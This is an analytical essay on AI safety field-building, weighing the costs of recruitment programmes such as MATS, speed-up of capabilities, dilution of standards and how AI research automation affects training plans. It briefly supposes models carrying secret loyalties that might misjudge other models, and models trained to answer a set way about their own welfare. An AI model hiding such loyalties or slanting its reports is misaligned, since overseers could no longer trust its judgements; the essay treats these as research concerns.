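Recruiting is worthwhile if it adds more research to the field than the recruiter would have done in the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher spends six months organising a workshop that brings in one person, then a tenth of her time for two years supervising them. She loses 0.7 years of research. If the recruit works for five years, is 60% as productive as she is, and had a 50% chance of joining the field anyway, recruiting them adds the equivalent of 0.5 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.5 years of her research. If they stay for only two years, it adds 0.6 years, which is less than she lost.

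The formula leaves out what the recruit would have done instead. One of Bergal's readers asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that not everyone should, but that two public health doctors they knew had done so and were doing exceptional work. A recruiter should subtract the value of the work a recruit gives up, which may be large for a good doctor and small for someone in an unsatisfying job.

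A critic commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the leaders of MATS, objects that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate". The critic argues that recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier one that doesn't matter, and that MATS has lost nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. This argument depends on the critic's opinion of which problems are real. But a field can lose recruits in this way without anyone noticing, especially if they still work on AI safety.

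Researchers can do both research and recruitment. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that the two complement each other and that researchers should spend more of their time helping with field-building. That is good advice for a small field, because its research is also its best way to attract people. But if the one person who knows how to test for secret loyalties spends two years running workshops instead of doing research, the participants will have less to learn from.

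### Do programmes speed up AI?

Some people think field-building has already done more harm than good. One of Bergal's readers argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. The reader wrote that anyone who counts them among the results should probably conclude that those efforts have been strongly negative so far. 80,000 Hours mentions related worries that the field sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential and made political agreement harder by associating safety with liberal politics.

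Bergal replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies must also credit them with the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She believes that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time for useful preparation. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than the early ones may have, because so much other money and talent now goes into it. Nobody can observe the world without the movement, so this part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled, and organisers today can more usefully ask where the next recruits will go.

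While recruiting for summer 2023, MATS argued that most of its fellows were postgraduates in technical subjects who would have worked in machine learning anyway. It paid less than an industry internship, which it thought would deter people who mainly wanted money. It also estimated, without measuring, that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". A later comment, apparently from someone at MATS, raised the figure to about 100, also without measurement, but accepted that ten was not unreasonable.

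Another of Bergal's readers defended programmes such as MATS with a hypothetical example. If the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from ten to one to seven to one. The reader considered an even split very pessimistic, and MATS reports eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

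A better ratio is only useful if people finish more safety work before AI reaches a dangerous level. If that level is ten years away, and 5% more capabilities researchers make progress 5% faster, AI will reach it in 10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 9.52 years. In that time, 1,500 safety researchers would do 1,500 × 9.52 ≈ 14,300 years of work, 43% more than the 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 years that would have been done without the programme.

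This result assumes that both effects are proportional to headcount. Computing power also limits progress in AI, so 5% more researchers might speed it up by less than 5%, though a few exceptional recruits could speed it up by more. The assumption is more doubtful for safety work. If each of the 500 recruits were only a tenth as useful as an existing safety researcher, safety work would grow by 5% and the gain would disappear. One reader fears that much of what people call safety research makes today's models reliable enough to deploy but doesn't help anyone control much more capable ones. If so, some of the 500 would count toward AI progress rather than safety.

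The calculation also assumes that extra researchers can make up for the lost time, nearly six months. They can't make up for all of it, because parliaments need time to pass laws and governments need time to negotiate, however many people study the problem. This matters particularly for AI-enabled coups, because many of the remedies are rules that companies, armies and legislatures would have to adopt.

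The ratio argument is much stronger for a field of 20 people. If a programme sent ten people into that field and ten into capabilities research, the field would grow by 50% and capabilities research by 0.1%. Few companies hire people to study coups or s-risks, so researchers get fewer offers that might tempt them away. However, the shortage of posts could also push them out, and a fellow who has learned to train models can easily find other work at an AI company.

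A company job may also conflict with the purpose of the research. Someone who studies AI-enabled coups could design safeguards inside an AI company, but their salary would come from people who might be in a position to seize power. One of Bergal's readers proposed judging programmes by the incentives their participants end up with. On this view, a programme is probably harmful if it mostly places people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and probably good if it places them where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. An organiser with 12 alumni can check this by looking at where each of them went.

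### Lower standards and deference

*AI safety undervalues founders* makes the most direct case for rapid growth. It reports that applications to MATS from mentors grow by half each year and those from fellows grow faster still, while the number of employed researchers grows by only a quarter. At that rate, the field would be six times its present size in eight years. The essay calls for a field 10 to 100 times its present size over the same period, which would require annual growth of 33% to 78%, and argues that the main constraint is a shortage of founders and training programmes. It acknowledges the writer's conflict of interest and describes many of its claims as "hot takes".

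The writer does not accept that such growth would dilute the field's quality. Programmes and funders can reject weak applicants at later stages, and most able people don't yet work on AI safety, so newcomers need not be worse than current researchers. Even if they are worse, their work adds to the total. For example, if 20 researchers recruited 20 others who were half as productive, average output would fall by 25% but total output would rise by 50%.

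The critic replied that rejecting people later causes problems. People drawn to a field and then turned away may feel they deserve its money and jobs, and some will try to get in by gaming its tests or pressing it to lower its standards. Applications and recommendations then become less reliable for everyone. The critic compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

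The writer answered that MATS had seen little such pressure and had become more selective with every round for four years, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But the critic pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were gaming the process. The critic also claimed that about half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The writer thought this was wrong, but agreed that fellows now probably spend more time on experiments and less on strategy questions.

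The writer and the critic seem to disagree mainly about which abilities matter. Mentors' ratings of fellows have risen, but this could be because newer mentors want different skills. To find out, the critic asked for ratings from the same mentors over time, but the writer did not provide them. A small programme can run an easier check by asking every fellow to write a page at the end on how the risk could lead to disaster and what their project would do about it.

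A few poor recruits matter far more in a small field. Three would be 0.3% of a field of 1,000, but 13% of a field of 23. A journalist who wants a comment on AI welfare may call only one person, and if that person claims that a chatbot is divine, other scientists may dismiss the subject for years. Hostile recruits are a further problem for research on coups and s-risks, which involves describing weaknesses that someone could exploit. Sixty people who joined within a year probably can't share drafts freely, the way twenty people who know one another can.

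Rapid recruitment can also put off the people a field most needs. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who do are hard to survey. In a small field, losing even a few people matters. If, hypothetically, only 40 consciousness scientists in the world were suited to work on AI welfare, a badly run conference that put off four of them would shrink the pool by a tenth.

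Newcomers may also defer too much to the people who train them. MATS advised its fellows to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them ("download but don't defer"), and some fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. Fellows had to explain in their research plans what threat they wanted to reduce and how their project would help. MATS also housed fellows from different research streams together so that they would hear opposing views.

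In a field with two senior researchers, fellows have no one else to ask for an expert second opinion. If those two have trained most of the other members, agreement among 20 people may be little stronger as evidence than agreement between two. Fellows can get some independence by living and working alongside people who study other risks. The field could also pay a sceptical philosopher or political scientist to criticise its research agenda once a year, which could catch a basic mistake before everyone has built on it.

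Funders can have the same influence. The MATS essay suggests that they restrict grants as a last resort if quality declines. That would work only if funders could recognise good research. Where one or two donors pay for nearly everything, researchers also already have a reason to agree with those donors. A field that depends on so few donors should be careful about growing faster than its funding diversifies.

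### Will training pay off in time?

The worry that newcomers will never catch up with AI systems is harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) would be able to set its own research questions.

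Fortune also reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the researchers have become unnecessary. Much of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments, and people still decided what to do.

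Anthropic's experience suggests where people remain necessary. Its Claude models now write most of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow part of a process limits how much one gains by speeding up the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share people still do + share AI does ÷ how much faster AI does it)

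If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't go more than five times as fast until people hand over some of the remaining 20% to it.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems, and some of it is based on their employees' impressions. Anthropic (2025), for example, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and concluded that AI was radically changing software developers' work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before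 fully automating it. The surveys may therefore be unreliable, but that doesn't mean change will be slow.

Someone who starts in January 2027 and takes a year to become useful would have about two months before OpenAI's target date of March 2028. A lawyer who needs three months would have 11 months, and a student who begins a four-year doctorate would finish nearly three years after the target. Bergal has seen many people become useful within a year, but accepts that the worry about recruits being ready too late counts against programmes for school pupils. Other readers of her essay argued that newcomers mostly help in ways other than research, such as explaining the risks to officials and the public.

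A field's needs may also change while it is training people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which it thinks unlikely. In the second, efficiency keeps improving while people continue to set the direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people. A doctorate started now could be very useful in the first future. In the second, its value would depend on whether the student had learned to choose questions and check answers. In the third, it would probably come too late.

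Employers already expect the second kind of change. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and left others to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These are impressions from a small sample, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were.

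AI agents could help a field of 20 people a great deal by running experiments it has no staff for. But OpenAI's AI research intern needs well-defined tasks, and many questions about gradual disempowerment or s-risks are not yet defined well enough to hand over. Someone must first work out what would count as an answer. Some results would also need unusually careful checking. A model with a secret loyalty might be a poor judge of whether other models have one, and a company's model might have learned in training to give a particular answer about its own welfare.

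The field therefore still needs recruits, but has less use for people who can only run experiments that someone else designed. Training should give fellows more practice in choosing questions and finding mistakes. For instance, a mentor could give a fellow three analyses written by AI agents, one with a serious error, and ask which conclusions to trust.

### A few experienced people or many beginners

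Suppose a funder can spend $600,000 a year on a small field. It could pay three experienced people $200,000 each, or eight beginners $75,000 each. Assume that the experienced people become useful after three months. The beginners take 18 months, during which each needs a tenth of an existing researcher's time, and are then half as productive. On these invented figures, the two choices would produce the following years of research, after subtracting the time spent on supervision:

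| Time from now | Three experienced people | Eight beginners | Eight beginners, if two leave after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 years | 14.3 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| 10 years | 29.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |

The beginners overtake the experienced people after about six and a half years, but they never do if two beginners leave and nobody replaces them. If the beginners became fully productive after four years, they would overtake after about four and a half years, although they would probably expect higher pay by then. The funder's choice therefore depends heavily on how soon it thinks the research has to be finished.

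Experienced people are a better choice when a field has only a few years to do its work, or too few mentors to supervise less experienced people. They also suit work that requires knowing how institutions operate. The people MATS Research interviewed said many technically strong candidates for policy jobs didn't understand how government works and couldn't learn it from reading alone. A former defence official could start on rules for military AI within weeks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that people could move into policy, communications and operations roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

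Experienced people may hesitate to leave a secure job for a field that might not last. One of Bergal's readers suggested insuring people who leave their jobs to start field-building projects. A funder would promise to pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, but the reader expected most people to need it for only a few months, if at all. Funders in a small field could make the same offer to a senior researcher.

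Beginners are the better choice when the questions will still matter in ten years and the field already has mentors and jobs for them. They are also worth training when no established discipline teaches the required mix of skills, such as the philosophy and machine learning needed for AI welfare. An expected increase in funding is another reason to start early. One of Bergal's readers expects much more money soon from donors connected with Anthropic, and it will be too late to start training the people who could use it once it arrives.

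Todd also points out that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence today, so they needn't plan for the same future. A field can likewise plan for more than one future. For AI-enabled coups, where Longview thinks the decisive steps could come within five years, most of the next posts should go to people who already know how armies, courts or AI companies work. For AI welfare, a field might start with two or three experienced scientists, then add doctoral students as those scientists become able to supervise them.
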